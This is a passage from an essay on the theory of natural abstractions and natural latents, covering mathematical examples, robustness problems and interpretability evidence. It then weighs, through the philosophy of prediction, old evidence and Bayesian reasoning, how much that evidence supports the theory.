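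The independence has to hold only within each agent's own model, so the theorem does not require either agent to be right about the world. But it guarantees only that if a human concept is natural, an AI system that meets the assumptions has the information needed to calculate it. The theory does not cover how the system encodes that information, so the calculation may be impractically hard. The system may also have many other concepts that people cannot translate.

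### A shared direction that is not a natural latent

Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, such as the results of coin flips in Paris and Tokyo. Suppose two networks both learn to report X₁, the Paris result, and each stores it along a direction in its activations. A linear probe can read this bit perfectly from either network, and a linear map can translate one network's representation of it into the other's. By the usual standards of interpretability research, the two networks share a linear feature.

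X₁ mediates between the two flips, but the Tokyo flip gives no information about the Paris flip, so H(X₁ | X₂) = 1 bit. This is the maximum for a fair bit, so redundancy fails completely.

This failure means the theorem does not guarantee that other agents will have the feature. A third agent could correctly assign a probability of one quarter to each combination of the two flips using a latent that is just a constant, and the Paris result can't be computed from a constant. The first two networks share the feature because they had the same task, and an agent with a different task would not need it. Finding the feature in a hundred more networks trained on the Paris flip would not change this.

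### A natural latent that no linear probe can read

Now suppose that X₁ and X₂ are always equal, and let Λ be their common value, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each part determines Λ, and knowing Λ leaves no uncertainty about either part, so Λ is a perfect natural latent.

Suppose a network stores Λ in two coordinates using an independent fair bit, a. The first coordinate is a. The second is the exclusive-or of a and Λ, written a ⊕ Λ, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

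| Λ | a | Activations (a, a ⊕ Λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0) |

Anyone who sees both coordinates can recover Λ by checking whether they differ, but a linear probe cannot separate its two values. The two activations for Λ = 0 sum to (1, 1), and so do the two for Λ = 1. Any weighted sum of the coordinates therefore has the same total over both pairs, so it can't be above a threshold for both members of one pair and below it for both members of the other.

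The best linear probe gets three cases out of four right. For example, a probe that answers 1 whenever the second coordinate exceeds the first is wrong only for (1, 0). Neither coordinate alone contains any information about Λ, so a researcher who examined the network one unit at a time would not detect it.

The example shows only that a variable can be a natural latent without being a linear feature. A trained network might never store anything this way, and if it needed Λ for its predictions, the argument from the output layer suggests that it would not store Λ this way near its output.

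### Findings that would bear on the conditions

Researchers have to test a network's feature for both conditions over separate parts of the world before they can connect it to the theorem. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with a picture of a bicycle, whose colour an observer can tell from any one of several small patches. A direction for the bicycle's colour might therefore pass the redundancy test, but it would probably fail the mediation test because the patches also share the same lighting. Someone who knew the bicycle was red could still use the brightness of one patch to predict the brightness of another.

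Some published findings are relevant to redundancy. If X₁ is a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge and X₂ is its caption, Claude 3 Sonnet can recover the same concept from either. Huh and colleagues' comparisons of pictures with captions provide similar evidence about broad categories. But a photograph and a caption are two descriptions of one scene, often produced by people, so their agreement does not show that the concept can be recovered from separate parts of the world. They may also share other information, such as the weather, and these studies do not check whether the concept accounts for all the information they share.

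Other researchers have trained networks on paired artificial images to separate the properties shared by both images from those found in only one. This is closer to what the theory requires. It shows that a network can extract redundant variables when its designers build that goal into the training, but not that ordinary training has the same result. The most direct attempt to find natural latents in an ordinary network is still Wentworth and Lorell's image editor, which did not work very well.

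*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggests a simpler way to test datasets, by looking for three variables where knowing any one makes the other two independent. Three such variables indicate a weaker kind of natural latent, called stochastic. X₁ does not have to determine this kind of Λ, but X₂ must add no information about Λ once X₁ is known. The translation guarantee in the 2025 paper needs the stricter, deterministic kind. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists too, with errors of a similar size. Their first proof contained an invalid step, and they published a new proof in August 2026. If the new proof holds up, researchers could search for stochastic latents, which are easier to detect, and know that deterministic latents, which have the translation guarantee, also exist.

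One could instead treat the network itself as the system, and *The Plan* suggests that natural latents might be relevant to networks in this way. A feature would be redundant within the network if several separate groups of neurons each carried it. But this would show how the network is organised, and the Paris result could pass the same test if the network kept several copies of it.

The theory's developers don't see language models as an obvious place to apply these results. In a discussion of the 2025 paper, one of them told a reader that anyone who tried to apply the work directly to language models was probably "very deeply confused" about natural abstractions and language. This fits Wentworth's preference for networks trained on images, but most of the best-known interpretability findings come from language models.

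### The choice of variables

Both conditions depend on how an observer divides the system into X₁ and X₂. The 2023 reviewers illustrated this with two particles on a line, both near +10 or both near −10 with equal probability. Each particle's position also varies slightly and independently, following a bell curve of the same width. If X₁ and X₂ are the two positions, then which side of zero they are on is almost exactly a natural latent. An observer can tell the side from either position, and once the side is known, the positions are independent.

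An observer could instead describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. Positions of 11 and 9 become a centre of 10 and a separation of 2, while −9 and −11 become a centre of −10 and the same separation. These two numbers contain the same information as the positions, but an observer can't infer the side from the separation. The centre and separation are independent, so the only natural latent over them is a constant. Physicists use both descriptions, and the reviewers saw no general way to decide which is right.

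Wentworth replied that physical influences are local and that this strongly favours one way of dividing up the world. For example, mixing the states of five distant patches of space into new variables makes no sense, because an agent's senses do not generally deliver them mixed that way. One reviewer was only partly persuaded and objected that describing many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it also seems reasonable, although it involves all of them at once. Many small local changes of description, applied to overlapping neighbourhoods, can also add up to a change that is not local.

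Locality is a good answer for the examples that motivate the theory. A camera records different places in different pixels, and two agents watching the same gas from outside have little reason to mix the states of its distant chunks. Locality helps less with text, because words next to each other on a page may describe events centuries apart, so the order of the text does not divide up the physical world. Researchers testing whether a language model's concept is natural would have to choose the division themselves, and the result could depend on their choice.

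### What noise does to a natural latent

Even slight noise can destroy an exact natural latent. *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) relates exact natural latents to older results in information theory. In 1973, Gács and Körner defined the common information of two variables as the most information that an observer can calculate with certainty from either one alone. If X₁ is a fair bit and X₂ is a copy of it, their common information is one bit. It falls to zero if there is any chance that noise will corrupt the copy.

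The table shows what happens when a random bit sometimes replaces the copy. Mutual information is how much one variable reveals about the other on average. The last column gives the redundancy error if Λ is X₁.

| Chance of replacement | Common information | Mutual information | H(X₁ \| X₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 1% | 0 bits | 0.955 bits | 0.045 bits |
| 10% | 0 bits | 0.714 bits | 0.286 bits |

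A little noise rules out an exact natural latent but leaves a good approximate one. Since real observations are always noisy, only the approximate version of the theory can apply to them. Wentworth and Lorell also say that only the approximate version applies in the interesting cases, so they prove their theorems with error terms.

The errors cannot always be made as small as one likes, however. In 1975, Wyner studied the simplest variable that fully explains why two others are correlated, which is the simplest exact mediator. It usually contains more information than the two variables share. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) derives the consequence from an identity that holds for any latent and any two parts:

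I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ)

I stands for mutual information. The left side measures the redundancy error by adding up the information each part gives about the latent when the other part is already known. The last term on the right is the mediation error. When mediation is exact, this term is zero, and the redundancy error equals the latent's information about the parts minus the information the parts share.

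For two normally distributed variables with correlation ρ, the smallest excess is log₂(1 + ρ) bits. As the correlation approaches 1, the excess approaches one bit, or half a bit for each variable. Allowing some mediation error reduces the excess, but even the best compromise leaves both errors at about a fifth of a bit when the variables are almost identical.

The half bit comes from doubling the data. If Alice and Bob each see an equally long run of rolls of the same biased die, adding Bob's rolls to Alice's halves the variance of her estimate. That gives her half a bit more information, however many rolls she has already seen.

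The same reasoning should apply to the temperature of two equal chunks of gas, but losing half a bit hardly matters there. A chunk with 10²⁰ molecules determines the temperature to roughly one part in ten billion, or about 33 bits. The same loss could matter for a concept that carries only a few bits. Discrete concepts can avoid the problem, as the 1% row of the table shows, because a small amount of noise rarely turns one value into another.

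### When two agents only nearly agree

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions, which two separately trained networks never do. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that this assumption cannot simply be relaxed to a small KL divergence. Suppose someone sends a million random bits through a channel. Alice is almost certain that the output is an exact copy of the input, but assigns probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to the output being random and unrelated to the input. Bob reverses these probabilities.

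Alice's natural latent is the whole message, a million bits, because both ends of the channel contain it. Bob's is a constant, because he thinks the ends have nothing in common. Both latents satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. The KL divergence between the two agents' predictions is only about 50 bits, even though their latents differ by a million bits.

How worrying this is depends on whether 50 bits counts as a small disagreement. A single transmission would normally favour one agent's belief over the other's by odds of about 10¹⁵ to one, so in ordinary terms Alice and Bob disagree completely. One reader of the post argued that scientists should sometimes change their concepts drastically after a small amount of decisive evidence, and doubted that two slightly different training sets would differ in the way Alice's and Bob's beliefs do. The counterexample rules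 out the simplest theorem that would have guaranteed similar natural latents in similar networks, but it does not show that such networks will have different ones.

In July 2024, Wentworth and Lorell offered a partial fix, which constructs a latent by randomly resampling each part of the system from its probability distribution given the other parts. If two agents both use this construction, what their latents imply can differ only by a bounded amount. In the channel example, the latents still differ by about a million bits in how much information they contain, but what they imply about the message differs by only about 100 bits on average. The bound grows with the number of variables, and they called it "mediocre", though still usable for systems divided into a few parts.

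*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*, from the following month, proves a theorem about a weighted mixture of several probability distributions. If a latent is approximately natural over the mixture and remains so when the weights change, it is approximately natural over each distribution separately. Neither latent in the channel example would meet this requirement. The whole message fails redundancy by a million bits if the output is unrelated to the input, and the constant fails mediation by a million bits if the output is a copy of the input. The theorem helps identify concepts that survive a change of belief, but it does not guarantee that any exist.

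This gap remained when the 2025 paper appeared. One of its authors told a reader that the theorems are not always robust when predictions agree only approximately, although a version based on the lengths of computer programs partly avoids the problem. Another reader objected that both agents in that version still observe exactly the same data. If the gap were fully closed, an AI system only slightly better than people at predicting some part of the world would have to contain the information that determines people's natural latents for that part. Until then, the theorem strictly applies only to idealised agents.

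### A guarantee and an informal forecast

Defenders can reply that the theorem states what would guarantee translation, and that these objections misread it as a claim about what networks do. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* accepts that a network's internal concepts could in principle have no faithful mapping to human ones, but does not expect this, partly because of what interpretability tools have already found. It presents the conditions as a way to connect the two sets of concepts. On this view, Alice can use the theorem to identify which of her concepts she can rely on Bob to have, by checking the conditions in her own model without examining his.

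This defence is right about the theorem, but it also means that shared features can neither refute the theorem nor confirm it.

Wentworth and Lorell come closer to a forecast in the discussion at the end of their paper. They expect that systems that predict some observations from others, with limited bandwidth somewhere in between, will often represent natural latents. Suppose X₁ consists of 12 random bits, two of which also appear in X₂, while the rest of X₂ is unrelated. A predictor could pass all 12 bits to the part of itself that predicts X₂, but only the two shared bits are useful. Those two bits are the natural latent, so any message that preserves all the useful information must determine them. If the predictor can pass only two bits, the message must be the natural latent in some form.

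They give a parallel argument from redundancy. A system whose conclusions must survive the loss of any single input should tend to track quantities it can recover from the remaining inputs. An example would be an animal that recognises a predator from whichever part of it is visible.

Both arguments are plausible, and the bandwidth argument is close to Wentworth's 2020 explanation of why networks with limited capacity should have simple embeddings. But Wentworth and Lorell present them as intuitions and do not prove that training leads to natural latents. A real network may have room for much more than the smallest mediator, and it may have to answer questions about details that only one part of the world contains, as the networks in the Paris example did.

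Researchers could test the forecast by training some predictors with wide channels and others with narrow ones on a simulated system whose natural latents they know. If the argument is right, the predictors with narrow channels should discard details found in only one part of the system and keep the natural latents. This would be a version of the third experiment that Wentworth proposed in 2021.

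## How much credit an after-the-fact fit deserves

Until someone tests the bandwidth forecast, the empirical case for abstraction theory rests on findings that researchers made without its help. Some of those findings were public before the theory existed. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1840s about how much such findings support a theory.

### Prediction and accommodation

A theory accommodates a fact if its author built it to fit that fact, and predicts the fact if she did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute over whether prediction counts for more to William Whewell, who argued that a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress the ignorant and should carry little weight with scientists. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes argued that a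 mere guess gains nothing from being made before the data are seen, but that people who propose a hypothesis that early usually have some other reason to believe it, which makes the hypothesis stronger.

The best argument for giving predictions more credit than after-the-fact fits is a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results and forecasts heads for the hundredth. Another writes down all 100 results before the first flip and gets the first 99 right. The lists are identical, but most people would trust the second person's hundredth forecast far more. The chance of guessing 99 flips correctly is about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰, so even if only one person in a billion can foresee coin flips, the second person is almost certainly one of them.

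Marc Lange changed Maher's case so that the 99 flips alternate between tails and heads. The two forecasts for the hundredth flip then seem about equally good, because anyone can see the pattern. On his analysis, prediction matters in Maher's original case because it suggests that something unseen connects the outcomes. Many philosophers now accept only this weaker view, in which successful prediction is a sign of some other merit.

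Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, connect the issue to overfitting, which means matching the noise in the data as well as the pattern. They use a score that estimates how well a model will predict new data:

score = log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose a straight line has two parameters and a log-probability of −20, while a wavy curve has eight and a log-probability of −16. The curve fits better, but subtracting k gives the line a score of −22 and the curve −24, so the line should predict better. Anyone who can calculate both scores doesn't need to know which data each scientist had seen. But when nobody can inspect how a theory was built, a successful prediction offers some reassurance that its author did not overfit.

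Abstraction theory has adjustable parts, such as which minds it covers and how to divide a system into pieces, though it has no parameters to count. Wentworth has changed his definitions several times, mostly because the mathematics failed, and there is no sign that he changed them to match interpretability results. The loosely defined parts are therefore a greater worry than ordinary overfitting, because they could fit many different results.

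John Worrall's account separates the two main findings more clearly. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, he argues that what matters is whether a fact follows from the core of a theory or only settles a detail the theory leaves open, regardless of whether the theory or the evidence came first. For example, the wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of sodium light, but physicists can calculate it from the pattern of bright and dark bands the light makes. The bands then support the completed theory only if there are independent reasons to believe that light is a wave.

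Linearity is a detail of this kind. Someone could add to abstraction theory the claim that minds store natural abstractions as directions, but only because researchers had already found directions. Convergence, by contrast, is part of the theory's core. Worrall's test also weakens the objection that some of the evidence is older than the theory, because a fact the theory's author already knew can still count if he didn't need it to construct the theory. Wentworth's argument from noise and limited capacity doesn't need the tree units in image generators, so those units can support the theory even though they were found first.

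Eric Barnes would disagree, because he considers what evidence led a scientist to endorse the theory. Wentworth based his 2020 forecast partly on concepts like "tree", so by Barnes's standard those concepts were not new support. Worrall's account is the better guide to whether the theory is true, while Barnes's is better for deciding how far Wentworth's success should make people trust his judgement.

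Presenting an old finding as a new prediction is still misleading. *State of the field*, a survey of this debate, describes a scientist who claims to have predicted data she already had. This seems dishonest, and a natural explanation is that she claims more support than she has. But Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that old data can also have an advantage, because they are less likely to have been manipulated to suit the hypothesis. For example, nobody in 2013 could have chosen word vectors to fit a theory from 2020.

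### Evidence that was already known

Clark Glymour argued in 1980 that old facts create a difficulty for Bayesian accounts of evidence, in which e supports h if learning e raises the probability of h:

P(h | e) > P(h)

If a scientist is already certain of evidence e, then P(e) = 1 and P(h | e) = P(h) for any hypothesis h, so e apparently cannot support h. Eells notes that this seems to prevent known evidence from supporting new theories, which conflicts with Glymour's historical cases. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit departed from Newton's predictions long before Einstein explained why, and the discrepancy is still a standard example of evidence for general relativity.

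Garber called this the problem of old evidence and suggested that the scientist does learn something new, namely that the theory accounts for the old fact. In *Putting on the Garber Style?*, Howson rejects solutions of this type and defends a simpler one, that the scientist should use the probabilities she would have had if she did not already know the fact.

For abstraction theory, this means asking how likely the findings would have seemed to someone who had never heard of them. Wentworth has argued, for example, that science could not work the way it does unless the world often allowed small summaries. The success of science has long been known, but it is good evidence for abstractability if a world without such summaries would have had much less science. The weakness of the method is that people have to imagine not knowing the findings. After years of demonstrations with "king" and "queen",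 it is hard to estimate how surprising a linear analogy between words would have been.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Let U be the universality hypothesis. Bayes' theorem gives its probability after a finding e:

P(U | e) = P(e | U) P(U) / [P(e | U) P(U) + P(e | not U) P(not U)]

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that someone starts with a 50% chance that universality is true. She thinks researchers had a 90% chance of finding linear features if it is true and an 85% chance if it is false, because the output layer and the training method favour representing features as directions either way. Finding them would then raise her probability only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.85), or about 51%.

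Convergence between networks is stronger evidence for universality. If a reader starts at 50% and gives convergence a 90% chance under universality and a 40% chance otherwise, seeing it raises her probability of universality to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or about 69%. The 40% is that high because networks trained on similar human data could learn similar features even if very different minds would not.

She can combine the findings by multiplying the ratios 0.9/0.85 and 0.9/0.4, which gives about 70%, only if the findings are independent both when universality is assumed true and when it is assumed false. A common cause, such as a shared training method, could make them dependent. If every network that converged also had linear features, the chance of finding both would equal the chance of finding convergence, and linearity would add nothing to the 69%.

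The error is small here because linearity is weak evidence. It becomes serious when there are several findings of convergence. Suppose three studies, using different measures, each report a match that has a 90% chance under universality and 40% otherwise. Treating them as independent would raise the probability of universality from 50% to about 92%. But if shared data would produce either all three matches or none, the second and third studies add no evidence about universality, and the probability stays at the 69% reached after the first.

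The result depends heavily on the 40%:

| Chance of convergence if universality is false | Probability of universality after finding it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90% |
| 20% | 82% |
| 40% | 69% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 53% |
| 90% | 50% |

Two people can therefore accept the same experiments and still disagree about whether they confirmed universality, because they disagree about how much of the similarity is due to shared data. A match between two language models trained on overlapping web text belongs in a row near the bottom. The similarity between human and macaque brain activity belongs higher up, but not at the top, because the two species share ancestry. A commenter on *An Ontology of Representations* argued that attributing similarities to shared data alone underrates how much the world's structure over time constrains what systems learn. If so, many findings belong in a higher row than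 a sceptic would choose.

### Support that does not spread to the mathematics

Universality is the weaker part of abstraction theory. Suppose the redundant information hypothesis has a 40% chance of being true if universality is. This figure is also invented, and is unrelated to the 40% for convergence. The probability that both are true starts at 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.20. The finding of convergence raises it to 0.69 × 0.4, or about 0.28.

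If the finding of convergence bears only on universality, the chance of R given universality is still 40%. The combination of the two then rose from 0.20 to 0.28 only because universality became more probable, so the rise doesn't show that convergence confirmed the mathematical theory. Replacing R with "Mars once had life", also given a 40% chance, would produce the same rise.

Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction. Nelson Goodman described a similar fault in what he called arbitrary conjunctions, where establishing one part makes the others no more credible. An example is the claim that the sun is made of helium and 17 is a prime number. Abstraction theory is less arbitrary than that, since R is meant to explain why universality is true. But evidence supports R itself only if that evidence is more likely when R is correct than when universality holds for some other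 reason.

Wentworth and Lorell tried to get evidence of this kind with their image editor. Suppose a crude editor had a 70% chance of working badly if R is true and an 80% chance if universality is true without R. Its failure would lower the 40% probability of R only to about 37%. Its success, with chances of 30% and 20%, would raise the probability to 50%. An editor designed to widen the gap between these chances could have provided much stronger evidence either way.

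### What would count against the hypothesis

Karl Popper thought that a confirmation should count only if the theory had made a risky prediction. The blog post *Abstractions are not Natural* questions whether the natural abstraction hypothesis makes any. It claims that when systems share concepts, they do so almost entirely because they are similar to one another.

Its clearest example is a game on a grid of 36 black or white pixels. One program scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and another for making a white rim around a black square. Both see the whole grid and must keep their code short. The first will probably use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "middle". The post gives similar cases for systems with different senses, surroundings or memory. A defender of the theory could dismiss each case by requiring the systems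 to be alike in that respect, but would eventually be left with the trivial claim that identical systems learn identical concepts.

In the comments, the post's author complained that defenders readily agreed that many systems don't converge, then moved on to another part of the theory without treating this as evidence against it. The author therefore asked one of them what would count as strong evidence against the hypothesis.

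That defender answered in terms of the mathematics, saying that if researchers looked for natural latents in different AI systems and the systems did not converge, this would be evidence against the hypothesis or would disprove it. But the defender also thought the hypothesis was true under a restricted set of assumptions, though how restricted was still unknown, and saw it mainly as a useful way to look at cognition. This leaves the hypothesis at very little risk of being disproved, because a defender could respond to any failure by restricting the assumptions further.

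Another commenter had already made a stronger prediction from the hypothesis, that systems in mostly the same environment should converge even if their goals and constraints differ. A lack of convergence across such differences would be "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis. The prediction applies only if training rewards fairly general abilities and the system acquires them, and the pixel game meets neither condition. Systems with different senses should also converge, though they may need greater abilities to do so. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, for example, but found both concepts useful as their capabilities grew.

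Researchers could refute this version of the hypothesis by training capable agents with different goals in one rich simulated world and finding that the agents' concepts had little in common. They would have to decide beforehand how to measure general ability, because otherwise a defender could dismiss any agent that failed to converge as too narrow. They would also have to give an agent that lacked a concept a fair chance to learn it.

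For less capable systems, which may share fewer concepts, the same commenter based the hypothesis on discreteness. That claim could in principle turn out to be false, but sparse dictionaries leave open whether concepts are discrete, so nobody can yet credit the hypothesis with a successful prediction.

A third commenter took the hypothesis to mean that a shared environment explains more of the agreement between minds than their internal similarities do. This is a matter of degree, which researchers could measure by varying the environment and the agents separately. A fourth put both players on the same pixel board, where each would need the other's concepts to predict the other's moves. The example shows that agents with different goals can still share concepts. But if a concept becomes natural whenever some agent uses it, almost any concept could qualify. The fourth commenter accepted that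 human knowledge of bee dances was natural only in a trivial way.

There can be good reasons to explain away a failed prediction. During the solar eclipse of 1919, astronomers measured how much the sun bends starlight, and one set of images from Brazil seemed to contradict general relativity. They discarded those images because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Deborah Mayo considers this legitimate because the images gave good evidence of the damage, although another philosopher has questioned how strong that evidence was. Wentworth's explanation that image classifiers rely on texture because of convolution can also be checked. If he is right, otherwise similar networks without convolution should rely less on texture. The explanation that a system was not general enough can't be checked this way until someone has a measure of generality.

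Koepke and colleagues found that better reasoning no longer brings language models closer to vision models. This is weak evidence against the claim that ability compensates for different senses, because their measure does not distinguish a missing concept from a difference in emphasis.

### Credit for unifying or guiding research

Defenders can reply that a young theory shouldn't be judged only by its successful predictions. The theory of natural abstractions tries to explain with one mechanism why a few numbers describe a gas, why children learn words from a handful of examples, and why separately trained networks resemble one another. If noise destroys all but a little redundant information in each case, evidence from one field should support the theory's claims in the others.

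Such a link would weaken the objection about irrelevant conjunction. In the earlier calculation, convergence had a 90% chance under universality whether or not R was true. Suppose instead that the chance is 96% with R and 86% without it, which still gives 90% overall. Finding convergence would then raise the probability of R given universality from 40% to about 43%. The credit for unification is small because other explanations of universality also predict convergence. It would be larger for a finding that those explanations make unlikely.

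A theory can also earn credit by helping researchers decide where to look. Imre Lakatos judged a research programme by the series of theories it produces around a stable core. A programme makes theoretical progress if each new version predicts a new fact, and empirical progress if some of those predictions turn out to be correct. Wentworth's core idea has survived the loss of both the linear approximation and the proof he announced in 2022. The latest version makes new predictions, including the one about narrow channels, so the programme has some claim to theoretical progress, but its empirical progress is much harder to demonstrate.

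It is hard to name an interpretability result that abstraction theory guided. The work on superposition and sparse dictionaries came out of interpretability research itself. Wentworth's own experiments on image networks come closest, but their results were mixed and partly unpublished, so other researchers had little to build on.

Even if the theory clearly guided interpretability research, that would not prove it true. Johannes Kepler's *Mysterium Cosmographicum* (1596) made successful predictions from claims that astronomers later rejected entirely. But such guidance would show that the theory's mathematics helps interpretability in a way that merely expecting shared concepts does not. For example, a researcher could rank the entries of a sparse dictionary by how many separate parts of a scene reveal each one. If this ranking predicted which entries reappear in other networks better than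 their frequency in the data did, she would have used the theory's idea of redundancy to learn something about networks.
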